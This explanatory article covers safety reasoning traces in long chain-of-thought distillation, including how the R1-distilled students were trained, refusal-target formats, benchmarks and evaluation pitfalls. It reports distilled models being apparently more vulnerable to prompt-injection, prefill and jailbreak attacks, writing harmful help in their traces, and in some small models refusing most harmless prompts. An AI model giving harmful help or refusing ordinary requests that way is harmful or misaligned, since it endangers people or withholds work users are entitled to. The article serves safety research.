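# Safety reasoning traces in long chain-of-thought distillation data

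## Reasoning distillation and what a safety trace is

Reasoning distillation teaches a small language model, the student, to work through hard problems by training it on solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher is usually a reasoning model, which writes out its working between a pair of thinking tags before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting over. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or a long chain of thought. It often runs to several thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

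When DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it also released six student models, known as the R1-distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, letting it improve by trial and error for over 10,000 steps. It solved 47.0% of the problems in the same contest, while the student trained from the same starting model solved 72.6%.

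The training can also make a student less safe. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) found that the largest of the six was less safe than the chat model it started from. Researchers responded with more data of the same kind, but with reasoning that identifies a harmful request and ends in a refusal. These examples are safety traces, and a student learns from them the same way it learns mathematics.

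### How the student learns

Someone who wants to distil a reasoning model collects prompts, has the teacher respond to each, throws out the bad responses and trains the student on the rest. The training is supervised fine-tuning: the student reads the prompt and the teacher's response up to some point, predicts the next token, and has its weights adjusted so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. In one line, the student minimises

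$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}), \qquad y = y_{\text{CoT}} \oplus y_{\text{ans}}$$

Here D is the set of training examples, x is a prompt and y is the teacher's response, which consists of the trace, y_CoT, followed by the final answer, y_ans (⊕ denotes concatenation). The response is |y| tokens long, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is all the response tokens before it. p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to a token. The inner sum runs over the response only. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), for example, computes no loss on the question, so the student learns to respond to harmful requests but is not trained to write them.

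This formula weights every response token equally, so a trace of five thousand tokens counts far more than the few hundred tokens of answer that follow it. It has no term for whether a response is correct or harmless. The student learns to copy what is in D, so anyone who wants it to refuse certain requests has to include refusals in D.

In reinforcement learning, the trial and error mentioned above, the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A low score can therefore discourage a harmful answer directly, which imitation cannot do.

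### How DeepSeek made the R1-distilled models

To build the teacher, DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on a few thousand conversational traces, ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuned again on a large mixed dataset, and then ran reinforcement learning a second time. This last stage introduced safety training, using a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled safe or unsafe. The reward model scored the whole response, including the trace. The safety and helpfulness rewards applied only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps.

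The student models were trained on the large mixed dataset from the middle of this process. It has 804,745 examples, usually rounded to 800,000. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks them down by type, and the shares below are calculated from its counts and average lengths.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
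| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |

For the reasoning part, about 600,000 examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The responses came from the checkpoint at the end of the first round of reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek elsewhere describes the data simply as generated with DeepSeek-R1. That checkpoint had not yet been through the stage with the safety reward.

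The other 200,000 or so examples are the ones that might include refusals. DeepSeek lists writing, factual questions, translation, "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself) and software engineering tasks such as program repair and web development. The list does not mention harmful requests or refusals. DeepSeek took some of the examples from the fine-tuning data of an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks it had DeepSeek-V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, but it included none for a simple greeting. DeepSeek does not itemise the reused data, so it may contain some harmful requests and refusals. The amount would be small, because the whole general category accounts for only 6% of the tokens.

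DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on these examples for two to three passes, with responses of up to about 32,000 tokens. A student's source model is the checkpoint it starts from. Four of the source models belong to the Qwen2.5 family (mathematics versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and general versions with 14 and 32 billion), and two belong to Meta's Llama family. Only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is an instruct model, meaning a chat model that has had instruction and safety training. The other five source models had not been through a chat model's safety training.

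DeepSeek stopped training the students after fine-tuning. It expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially but left that to other researchers, since its aim was to show that distillation works. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the teacher had a dedicated safety reward, while no safety-specific training is on record for the students. The students could learn the teacher's caution only from the fine-tuning text, and most of that text was mathematics and code from before the safety stage.

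### Four ways to write a refusal

Suppose someone wants to repair this with extra training examples, and one of the prompts asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to hand over their bank details. Wang and colleagues illustrate their data with a similar request. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide what text the student should learn to produce in response. The table shows the four kinds of target that researchers compare, using made-up wording.

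| Kind of target | Text between the thinking tags | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | (none) | I can't help with that. |
| Fixed one-line thought | This request is harmful, so I should refuse. | I can't help with that. |
| Free-form trace | The user wants an email that tricks people into giving away their bank details. That is phishing, and anyone who falls for it could lose their savings. Could this be for staff training? Nothing in the request suggests it; the stated aim is to get the details. I'll decline, and offer help with spotting such emails. | I can't help write an email meant to trick people out of their bank details. I can explain how to recognise one and where to report it. |
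| Trace that cites a written rule | This falls under the policy on privacy and personal data. The policy says to refuse requests to obtain someone's financial information by deception, and it permits general advice on protecting that information. The user states the deceptive aim outright, so the first rule applies. I should refuse and can offer the permitted advice. | I can't help with obtaining people's bank details by deception. I can explain how to protect an account against this kind of fraud. |

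A safety trace is a training example whose reasoning weighs whether a request is harmful before refusing or answering it. The last two rows qualify. The one-line thought doesn't, because it gives a verdict without weighing anything, and the student can memorise it since the same sentence goes with every harmful prompt. A bare refusal has no reasoning. A safety trace can also end in a helpful answer. If the prompt had asked how to recognise a deceptive email from someone posing as a bank, the trace might contain reasoning that the request resembles phishing but the user wants to avoid being cheated, followed by a full answer. This is called a benign counterexample, which pairs a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one with reasoning that ends in a helpful answer.

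The four targets train different parts of the student's output. With a bare refusal, the inner sum in the loss covers only the answer's tokens. The student still writes a trace in use, because hundreds of thousands of earlier examples taught it to, but the new training has given it no example of what that trace should contain. This could matter a good deal because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues explain, whether an ordinary chat model refuses or complies is settled by the first words of its response, whereas in a reasoning model it can be settled anywhere in the trace. Their experiments on four reasoning models confirmed that the trace affects the outcome, since the final answers to a prompt varied much less between refusal and compliance once they held a particular trace fixed.

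The targets also differ in how much work they take to produce. A script can produce the first two without a teacher. A free-form trace needs a teacher that reasons sensibly about harmful requests, and some check that it did. For the fourth kind, the builder also needs written rules and has to give the teacher the relevant ones while it writes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks for help finding witnesses in order to threaten them. DeepSeek-R1's trace restates the request, cites the first section of the harassment policy as grounds for refusal, considers whether to redirect the user and decides against it. The student trains on the request, the trace and the answer, but not the policy, so it can learn the rules only from what the traces quote or paraphrase.

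### Deliberative alignment

The idea of training a model to reason over written safety rules comes from OpenAI, which published it in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give that model prompts from various safety categories, with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation). Collect its traces and answers, keep those that a reward model with access to the rules scores well, and delete the system prompt from the examples.
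3. Fine-tune the model on what remains. As the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them in its trace.
4. Run reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the responses.

OpenAI argued for this on the grounds that older methods don't show the model the rules. In Constitutional AI, for example, a written set of principles is used to produce training labels, and the model must infer the principles from many labelled examples. Putting the rules into the trace teaches them directly and lets the model apply them to new cases. In OpenAI's sample, its model o1 receives a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. In the trace, the model decodes the message, which asks for a payment method that police cannot track, identifies the encoding as an attempt to get round the policy, and decides to refuse.

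OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This result is encouraging, but the models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The open datasets adopt only the middle part of OpenAI's procedure. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of rule-citing trace and write their own rules from AI companies' public usage policies, but they train with supervised fine-tuning alone. They say the original is hard for others to repeat because it relies on proprietary data and an expensive combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's model also trains on traces it wrote itself, while an R1-distilled model trains on traces from a different, much larger model. A result for o1 is therefore weak evidence about how a thousand traces will affect a 7-billion-parameter student.

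### The tests

Nine tests come up repeatedly in this research, and four of them supply harmful requests. StrongREJECT contains about 310 requests that violate AI companies' usage policies. It comes with a scorer that rates each response from 0 to 1 according to whether it refuses and, if not, how specific and convincing the help is. JailbreakBench has 100 kinds of misuse, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. WildJailbreak consists of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded or framed so that a model will not refuse them. Language models wrote these prompts using tactics from real users' conversations, and both Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues test on a random 250. BeaverTails is a large collection of questions and answers with human judgements of harmlessness and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues also draw training prompts from it, so anyone testing on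 it should check for overlap.

XSTest measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Its harmless prompts use alarming words innocently, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes unsafe prompts to detect models that agree to everything. Wang and colleagues give one point for a full answer to a harmless prompt and half a point for a partial refusal.

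The remaining four benchmarks measure reasoning. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which the R1-distilled models already score between 84% and 95%, so it has little room to show improvement. GPQA consists of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and evaluations usually use a 198-question subset called Diamond. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems as they appear and runs the model's code against test cases. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the high-school contest used for the scores at the start of this section, and it has only 30 questions a year. DeepSeek averaged over 64 answers to each question, while Wang and colleagues took one, so a change in the result of a single question moves their score by 3.3 points.

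## Measuring whether distillation made the student less safe

A student's safety score doesn't show on its own what distillation did to it. When Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student the full StrongREJECT set, it responded safely to only 36.4% of the requests. The reasoning traces may have weakened a habit of refusing, or the model may never have had one. To find out, an evaluator has to test the model from before the training as well:

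1. Identify the student's source model.
2. Give the source model and the student the same harmful prompts, under the same settings.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt.
4. Have a judge label every response, with the student's trace and answer labelled separately.
5. Give both models harmless prompts too, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones.

The first step sounds trivial, but several published comparisons get it wrong.

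### The source model and its sibling

DeepSeek lists its source models in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, and the model table in Jiang and colleagues' paper matches that list. The last column of the table below gives the instruct models that researchers often use for comparison.

| Student | Source model | Instruct model of the same family |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct |
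| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | the source model itself |

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, traces the lineage of four of the students. At 32 billion parameters, for example, the Qwen team pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and then trained it further to produce the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. DeepSeek produced the student by training Qwen2.5-32B, not the chat model, on reasoning traces. The student therefore never had the chat model's safety training and can't have lost it in distillation. A difference in safety between the two models combines the effects of the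 Qwen team's chat training and DeepSeek's traces, and the scores aren't enough to separate them.

Comparing siblings, two models trained from the same base, helps someone choose which to deploy, but the difference between them should not be read as damage done by distillation. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states that three 32B reasoning models, including DeepSeek's student, all started from Qwen's 32B instruct model. DeepSeek's own list of source models contradicts this. The instruct model gave harmful responses to 16.7% of the paper's prompts and DeepSeek's student to 50.7%, but these scores compare two siblings, not one model before and after distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) names an instruct model as the source of all six students, which is true only of the largest.

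The choice of comparison model can reverse the result. Jiang and colleagues compared the 70B student with its source model and with Llama-3.1-70B, the pretrained model behind that source. GPT-4o judged which of two responses to the same prompt was safer. It favored the student in 76.6% of comparisons with the pretrained model, but in only 32.3% of comparisons with the source model, which it favored in 45.7%.

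These percentages are not safety rates, although a caption in the paper describes the 32.3% as the share of the student's responses that were safe. Jiang and colleagues first used a safety classifier to select pairs with flagged responses, which left 350 pairs and excluded prompts that both models refused. The paper doesn't make clear whether one flagged response was enough to keep a pair. If both had to be flagged, the filter also removed every prompt that the source model refused and the student answered, and those are the clearest signs of a loss of safety. The test is good evidence about which model did better on prompts that drew flagged responses, but it can't measure the size of the difference over a whole test set.

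### Comparisons with the right source model

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the size of the difference in safety between an R1-distilled model and the model it was made from. It compares Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the student DeepSeek made from it on seven tests, using GPT-4o as the judge for most of them.

| Test | Size | Measure | Source model | Student |
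|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (requests that break regulations or company policies) | 5,694 | Safety rate | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 377 | Safety rate | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Code interpreter (malicious use of a code tool) | 500 | Safety rate | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Spear phishing (deceiving a simulated victim over several turns) | 200 | Safety rate | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the input) | 251 | Attack success rate | 25.1% | 39.0% |
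| WildGuard (jailbreak prompts) | 810 | Attack success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| XSTest (harmless prompts only) | 250 | Full answers | 96.8% | 94.8% |

The student did worse on the first five tests, and its score fell by a very large amount on the code interpreter test. The 6.9-point fall on AIR-Bench is far larger than chance would produce with 5,694 prompts. The 4.8-point fall on the MITRE test, which has 377 prompts, is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be noise. The phishing score could hardly get worse, because the source model had already attempted the deception in 96% of conversations.

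The student scored 7.6 points better than its source model on 810 jailbreak prompts, a difference more than three standard errors from zero. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that distillation harmed safety in all their tests. The changes within AIR-Bench were also uneven, which a single average can hide. The source model was more than 20 points safer in categories such as security risks, while the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

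Counting unsafe responses also doesn't measure how harmful they are. On AIR-Bench prompts where both models responded unsafely, Zhou and colleagues used two reward models (classifiers that rate response quality) to score how helpful each response was. The student's responses were more helpful, which here means more harmful. Its phishing attempts also scored higher, 1.96 out of 5 compared with 1.61, though the grader was Llama 3.3, one of the two models under test.

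The R1-distilled family has only this one pair, so evidence on smaller models has to come from students that other groups trained from instruct models. One is s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen's 32B instruct model fine-tuned on about a thousand reasoning traces. Huang and colleagues gave both models 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and used that dataset's moderation model to judge the answers. The share judged harmful was 16.7% for the instruct model and 60.4% for s1.1-32B. It rose only to 29.5% for LIMO, another student trained from the same instruct model.

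These are true before-and-after comparisons, and the first shows a far bigger loss of safety than the AIR-Bench result for the 70B pair. The first also includes some mild cases. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks what "the f word" is in Spanish, and s1.1-32B reasons for several hundred words before giving a vulgar verb. This answer is labeled hate speech and offensive language. Such cases make the 60.4% figure less alarming, but they don't explain the rise, because the source model received the same prompts.

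The difference between s1.1 and LIMO also suggests that how much safety a model loses depends on the training. Jiang and colleagues tested two more reasoning models built from Qwen's 32B instruct model, and their scores were even further apart. On StrongREJECT, QwQ-32B-Preview responded safely 97.1% of the time and Sky-T1-32B-Flash 51.4%. Jiang and colleagues did not report a score for the source model, so we can't tell how much safety either one lost. But reasoning training clearly doesn't always produce a model that complies with direct harmful requests.

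Distillation can have a similar effect without reasoning traces. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that safety-trained students complied with harmful requests more often after distillation on harmless instruction-following data. The experiments did not cover mathematics, code or reasoning data.

### A test in which harmful responses fell

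Zhang and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom used a Chinese-language benchmark with two parts. A model first answers multiple-choice questions about risky content, then responds to risky questions, and the evaluators record whether it refuses and whether its response is harmful. Averaged over six pairs of models, the students identified risks less accurately than the instruct models (74.00% compared with 76.17%) but gave harmful responses less often (3.13% compared with 5.58%).

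In five of the six pairs, the student and the instruct model were trained separately from the same base model, so these averages are weak evidence about the effect of distillation. Well over half of the difference in harmful responses comes from the 1.5B pair, where a small mathematics chat model did especially badly. At 14B and 32B, the students gave more harmful responses than the instruct models, which gave none.

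However, the valid 70B pair shows the same surprising pattern as the averages. The student became worse at identifying risks in multiple-choice questions, with accuracy falling from 87.43% to 82.58%, but it handled risky content better in conversation. Its refusal rate rose from 52.48% to 55.08%, and its harmful response rate halved from 6.91% to 3.46%. Harmful responses fell from 32 to 16 out of 463, which is a small number of cases, but the drop is probably not due to chance.

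Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen little Chinese in pretraining and that DeepSeek's distillation data improved their grasp of it. This would explain why the result differs from those of the English tests, but nobody has tested it. The improvement was also uneven. The student refused more often when a question violated social values (81.20%, up from 72.18%) but less often when it involved discrimination (19.80%, down from 25.89%). Distillation lowered the 70B model's safety on most of the English tests of direct requests, by widely varying amounts, but these results and the jailbreak result are good reason not to claim that it did so everywhere.

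### Sampling several responses

A model that samples its words at random can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected K responses to each prompt, usually five, and scored them in three ways. If s_i is 1 when response i is safe and 0 when it is not, the scores for one prompt are

$$\text{Safe@1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i,\qquad \text{ConsSafe@}K=\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\ge \tfrac{K}{2}\Big],\qquad \text{Safe@}K=\prod_{i=1}^{K}s_i$$

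Safe@1 is the ordinary safety rate. ConsSafe@K is 1 if at least half of the responses are safe, and Safe@K is 1 only if all of them are. The evaluator then averages each score over the prompts. Suppose two models each give five responses to three harmful prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to prompt 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe responses to prompt 2 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
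| Safe responses to prompt 3 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Safe@1 | 67% | 67% |
| ConsSafe@5 | 67% | 67% |
| Safe@5 | 33% | 67% |

Both models give ten safe responses out of fifteen. Someone who can try each prompt five times will get a harmful response to two of the three prompts from model A but to only one from model B.

On the 60-prompt version of StrongREJECT, the 70B student had a Safe@1 of 60.0% and a Safe@5 of 33.3%. If every response had an independent 60% chance of being safe, all five would be safe for only about 8% of prompts (0.6⁵). The unsafe responses must therefore cluster on some prompts, while the model reliably refuses others. Safe@1 is better for measuring a change between two models because every response contributes to it. Safe@K is closer to what a persistent user will experience, but it falls as K grows, so it can only be compared at the same K. With 60 prompts, the Safe@5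 of 33.3% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also affects measured safety. When Jiang and colleagues raised it to 1.2, the 7B student's Safe@K fell from 30% to below 20%. Two other common sampling settings, top-p and top-k, had little effect. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but DeepSeek found that it made models with long outputs repeat themselves more, so it used 0.6 in its own evaluations. An evaluator who tests the source model and the student at different temperatures can't separate the effect of temperature from the effect of training.

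Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, so a tight length limit will cut off more unsafe responses than safe ones before the answer. The evaluator has to set a generous limit and report how many responses reached it.

### Checking the judge

Tens of thousands of long responses are too many for people to read, so an automatic judge labels most of them. Jiang and colleagues checked four judges against human labels. They collected 360 responses from six reasoning models, labelled each safe, unsafe or unsure, and dropped the unsure ones, which left 272.

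| Judge | How it works | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal string matching | Looks for stock phrases of refusal | 70.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | General content filter | 80.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | Language model fine-tuned to detect harmful responses | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard | Guard model (a classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe) | 88.2% |

Llama Guard is the best of the four, but it disagreed with the human labels on about one in every eight or nine responses. This rate covers only the clear cases, because almost a quarter of the original responses were too ambiguous to label.

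An error rate of 12% is larger than many of the differences that researchers want to measure. It doesn't necessarily invalidate them. If u is the true share of unsafe responses and the judge mislabels safe and unsafe responses equally often, at a rate e, the measured share is

$$m = u(1-e) + (1-u)e = e + (1-2e)\,u$$

The measured difference between two models is then 1 − 2e times its true size. With an e of 0.118, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7.6. These errors make a loss of safety look smaller, but they can't make one appear where there is none. The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models, which is doubtful when one model writes short refusals and the other writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, so an evaluator should check the judge's labels by hand on a sample of responses from each model.

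The studies also use different judges. For example, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Huang and colleagues used the BeaverTails moderation model. Safety rates therefore can't be compared across studies, though a before-and-after difference within one study is still meaningful.

### Judging traces and answers separately

A student can write harmful material in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Jiang and colleagues split responses from the R1-distilled models and DeepSeek-R1 into trace and answer, and used Llama Guard to judge each part.

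| | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace, safe answer | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT, the safety rate is 63.5% if only the answer counts and 41.1% if the trace must also be safe. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in the 70B student, whose traces were less safe than its answers on all four tests they checked. They describe two kinds of unsafe trace with a safe answer. In an example of the first kind, the prompt asks how to break into the United Nations' computer network. DeepSeek-R1's trace discusses phishing emails and a route through an outside supplier before identifying the request as illegal. The answer is a one-line refusal, but anyone who can see the trace has received some help. In the second kind, which is much less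 serious, the model identifies the risk early and looks for a safer way to respond, but includes some related information in the trace.

A before-and-after comparison has to use the answers as its main measure, because an instruct model writes no trace. Counting the student's traces too gives the student an extra chance to fail. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that can respond with or without a trace on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests. Without a trace, the models gave unsafe responses 9.3% of the time on average. With a trace, the rate was 16.3% if either the trace or the answer could count as unsafe, but 10.8% for the answers alone, so most of the apparent harm from reasoning was in the traces. But the effect on answers varied by model. Qwen3-32B's answers were nearly twice as likely to be unsafe when it reasoned first, while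 GLM-4.5-Air's became safer.

Trace scores also depend more on the judge. A trace that considers why a request is dangerous has to mention the danger, and a guard model may mistake this for harmful content. In one example from Li and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused to explain how to spread fake news. When they ran their guard model on the reasoning repeatedly, it returned "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" about 10% and "unsafe" about 10%. They took a majority vote over nine runs for every judgement, which removes random errors of this sort but doesn't help where the guard model is consistently wrong. They also found that an ordinary chat model classified more accurately and consistently if it first had to give a brief reason, though this takes longer and costs more.

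Safety traces are meant to contain reasoning about harm, so a judge that flags such reasoning will penalise a student for doing what it was trained to do.

### Measurements from 2026

Li and colleagues, at Huawei, compared 32 open models from thirteen families. The three least safe families were the R1-distilled models, Mistral-v0.3 and Seed-OSS. The safest was GPT-OSS, which also consists of reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, so the ranking fits the view that the content of the training matters more than whether a model reasons. However, the ranking describes worst cases, because Li and colleagues used each model's highest attack success rate on each test set across several settings, including some where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response.

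Li and colleagues also compared students with their source models, which is more relevant here. In one setting, they added text to the end of each harmful prompt that imitates a model starting to plan how to comply. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 7.9% for the 70B instruct model and 58.6% for the student. Li and colleagues give the source as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whereas DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If they tested the older model, they compared the student with a close relative of its source, but the difference is so large that the student was almost certainly more vulnerable to this attack than its actual source.

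The same setting gave a different result for three students with pretrained source models. The 32B student resisted the altered prompts better than Qwen2.5-32B, and distillation made little difference for the 7B and 14B students. One would expect this if the source models had no safety training to lose. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation systematically degrades safety, but their results support this much better for the 70B student than for the others.

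*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic gap, with safety scores of 80% for instruct models and 20% for distilled ones on a set of adversarial prompts called HADES. The study covered models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and every R1-distilled student in that range started from a checkpoint without a chat model's safety training. It compared DeepSeek's 1.5B student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although the two have different base models, since the student came from the mathematics version. The gap is a fair warning to anyone replacing a small chat model with a distilled one, but it doesn't measure the effect of distillation itself.

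Kini and colleagues also propose a measure of change that needs no judge. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reasoning model P and the instruct model Q on a prompt x:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,\big(\log P(y\mid x)-\log Q(y\mid x)\big)$$

The sum runs over every possible response y, which is far too many to list, so the evaluator samples responses from the reasoning model and calculates how much less probable they are, on average, under the instruct model. Kini and colleagues report that models with larger divergences tended to lose more on their other tests. Their toxicity results only partly fit this pattern. On prompts likely to draw toxic text, the divergence was similar for the distilled 1.5B model (357) and one trained with reinforcement learning (346). Yet average toxicity was 20.3% for the distilled group and 31.4% for the reinforcement learning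 group, compared with 17.7% for instruct models. These averages cover more models than the divergences do, so the comparison is rough. The divergence also adds up over every token, so a long trace raises it whether or not the content is harmful. It can't replace a test on harmful prompts, but it may be useful as a quick warning sign if Q is the true source model.

### Testing harmless prompts

A model's safety rate can change because it judges harm better or worse, or because it refuses more or less often in general. Testing on harmless prompts helps separate the two. On XSTest, Zhou and colleagues found that the 70B student fully refused 4.4% of harmless prompts (11 prompts), compared with 2.4% (6 prompts) for its source model. This difference is too small to show a real increase. However, the student refused fewer harmful requests on most tests and no fewer harmless ones, which counts against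 the idea that distillation made it more compliant in general.

In some smaller models, refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply. Kini and colleagues asked models whether the behaviour in short everyday scenarios was wrong, which gave them no reason to refuse. Instruct models refused 0.5% of the time and the distilled group 32.0%. A third group, which they labelled supervised fine-tuning, included a 1.5B version of s1.1 and refused 82.7% of the time. That group also refused 73.6% of ordinary questions about the news of 2023 and answered almost none correctly. Such models could score well on harmful prompts simply because they rarely answer anything.

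XSTest is a good first choice for this step because its unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of its harmless ones, so a model can't do well by reacting to the words alone. But with only 250 harmless prompts, it makes a change of a few points hard to detect. OR-Bench, a larger benchmark for over-refusal, has a hard subset of 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation step labeled safe. It also has 655 toxic prompts. Its labels are less certain than those of XSTest's handwritten pairs, but its size makes a small change between source model and student much easier to detect.

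## Why training on mathematics and code weakens refusals

Reasoning datasets for mathematics and code contain little or nothing about fraud or weapons, so it isn't obvious why a student model trained on them should comply with harmful requests more often. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that training causes forgetting by altering the weights that produced refusals. The other is that the student still recognises a harmful request but generates a justification for helping in its trace, and then complies.

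The repair depends on why refusals weakened. Almost any set of refusals might restore the habit of refusing if training erased it, but if the reasoning trace leads the student to comply, the repair has to change what the student writes in the trace.

Most of the R1-distilled models had little safety training to lose, so the clearest evidence on both explanations comes from student models such as s1.1, which were trained from instruct models.

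### Forgetting

The distillation loss has no term for safety, so a weight change that improves predictions on mathematics lowers the loss even if it also makes refusals less likely. Researchers first saw this effect in ordinary chat models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data unrelated to safety weakened refusals. Those studies attributed the effect to changes in the regions of the weights that safety depended on, a case of catastrophic forgetting.

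Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested whether reasoning data does more damage than other text. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. As a control, they kept the problem texts but trained the models to copy information from earlier in the text. The share of harmful responses rose by 5.27 percentage points after training on the reasoning data and fell by 0.05 points after training on the copying task. Exposure to mathematical text is therefore not enough to cause the increase. However, copying is an easy task and may have changed the weights less.

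The style of the reasoning made a larger difference. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one set of mathematics solutions to include lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or settling for part of the task, and another set to remove them. They trained eight models on each. Solutions with the lazy habits raised the share of harmful responses in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. With the habits removed, the average rise was about 2 points, and the share fell in five of the eight. The two sets were similar in length, so length doesn't explain the difference. Filtering the mathematics in a reasoning dataset might therefore protect safety a little. However, these were short solutions to school-level problems, so the result may not carry over to traces of several thousand tokens.

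Yan and colleagues also found that refusal and mathematics share some of the same neurons. They identified the neurons most strongly associated with refusal and switched them off. Harmful responses rose by 13.3 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful responses by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3. This would explain why training on mathematics disturbs refusals in particular. To measure the overlap, they combined two changes in the neurons' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text):

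$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

Here δ_safe is how much activations shrink on harmful requests after the training, and δ_math is how much they grow on mathematics problems. The score, which Yan and colleagues call the reciprocal activation shift, is high only when both changes are large. Its correlation with the rise in harmful responses over the course of training averaged 0.65 across four models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. The correlation for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the possible warning sign discussed in the previous section, averaged only 0.23 and was strongly negative for one model. They calculated the divergence on mathematics prompts, so it might do better on harmful ones, but the result is a reason not to rely on it. Each correlation is based on very few checkpoints.

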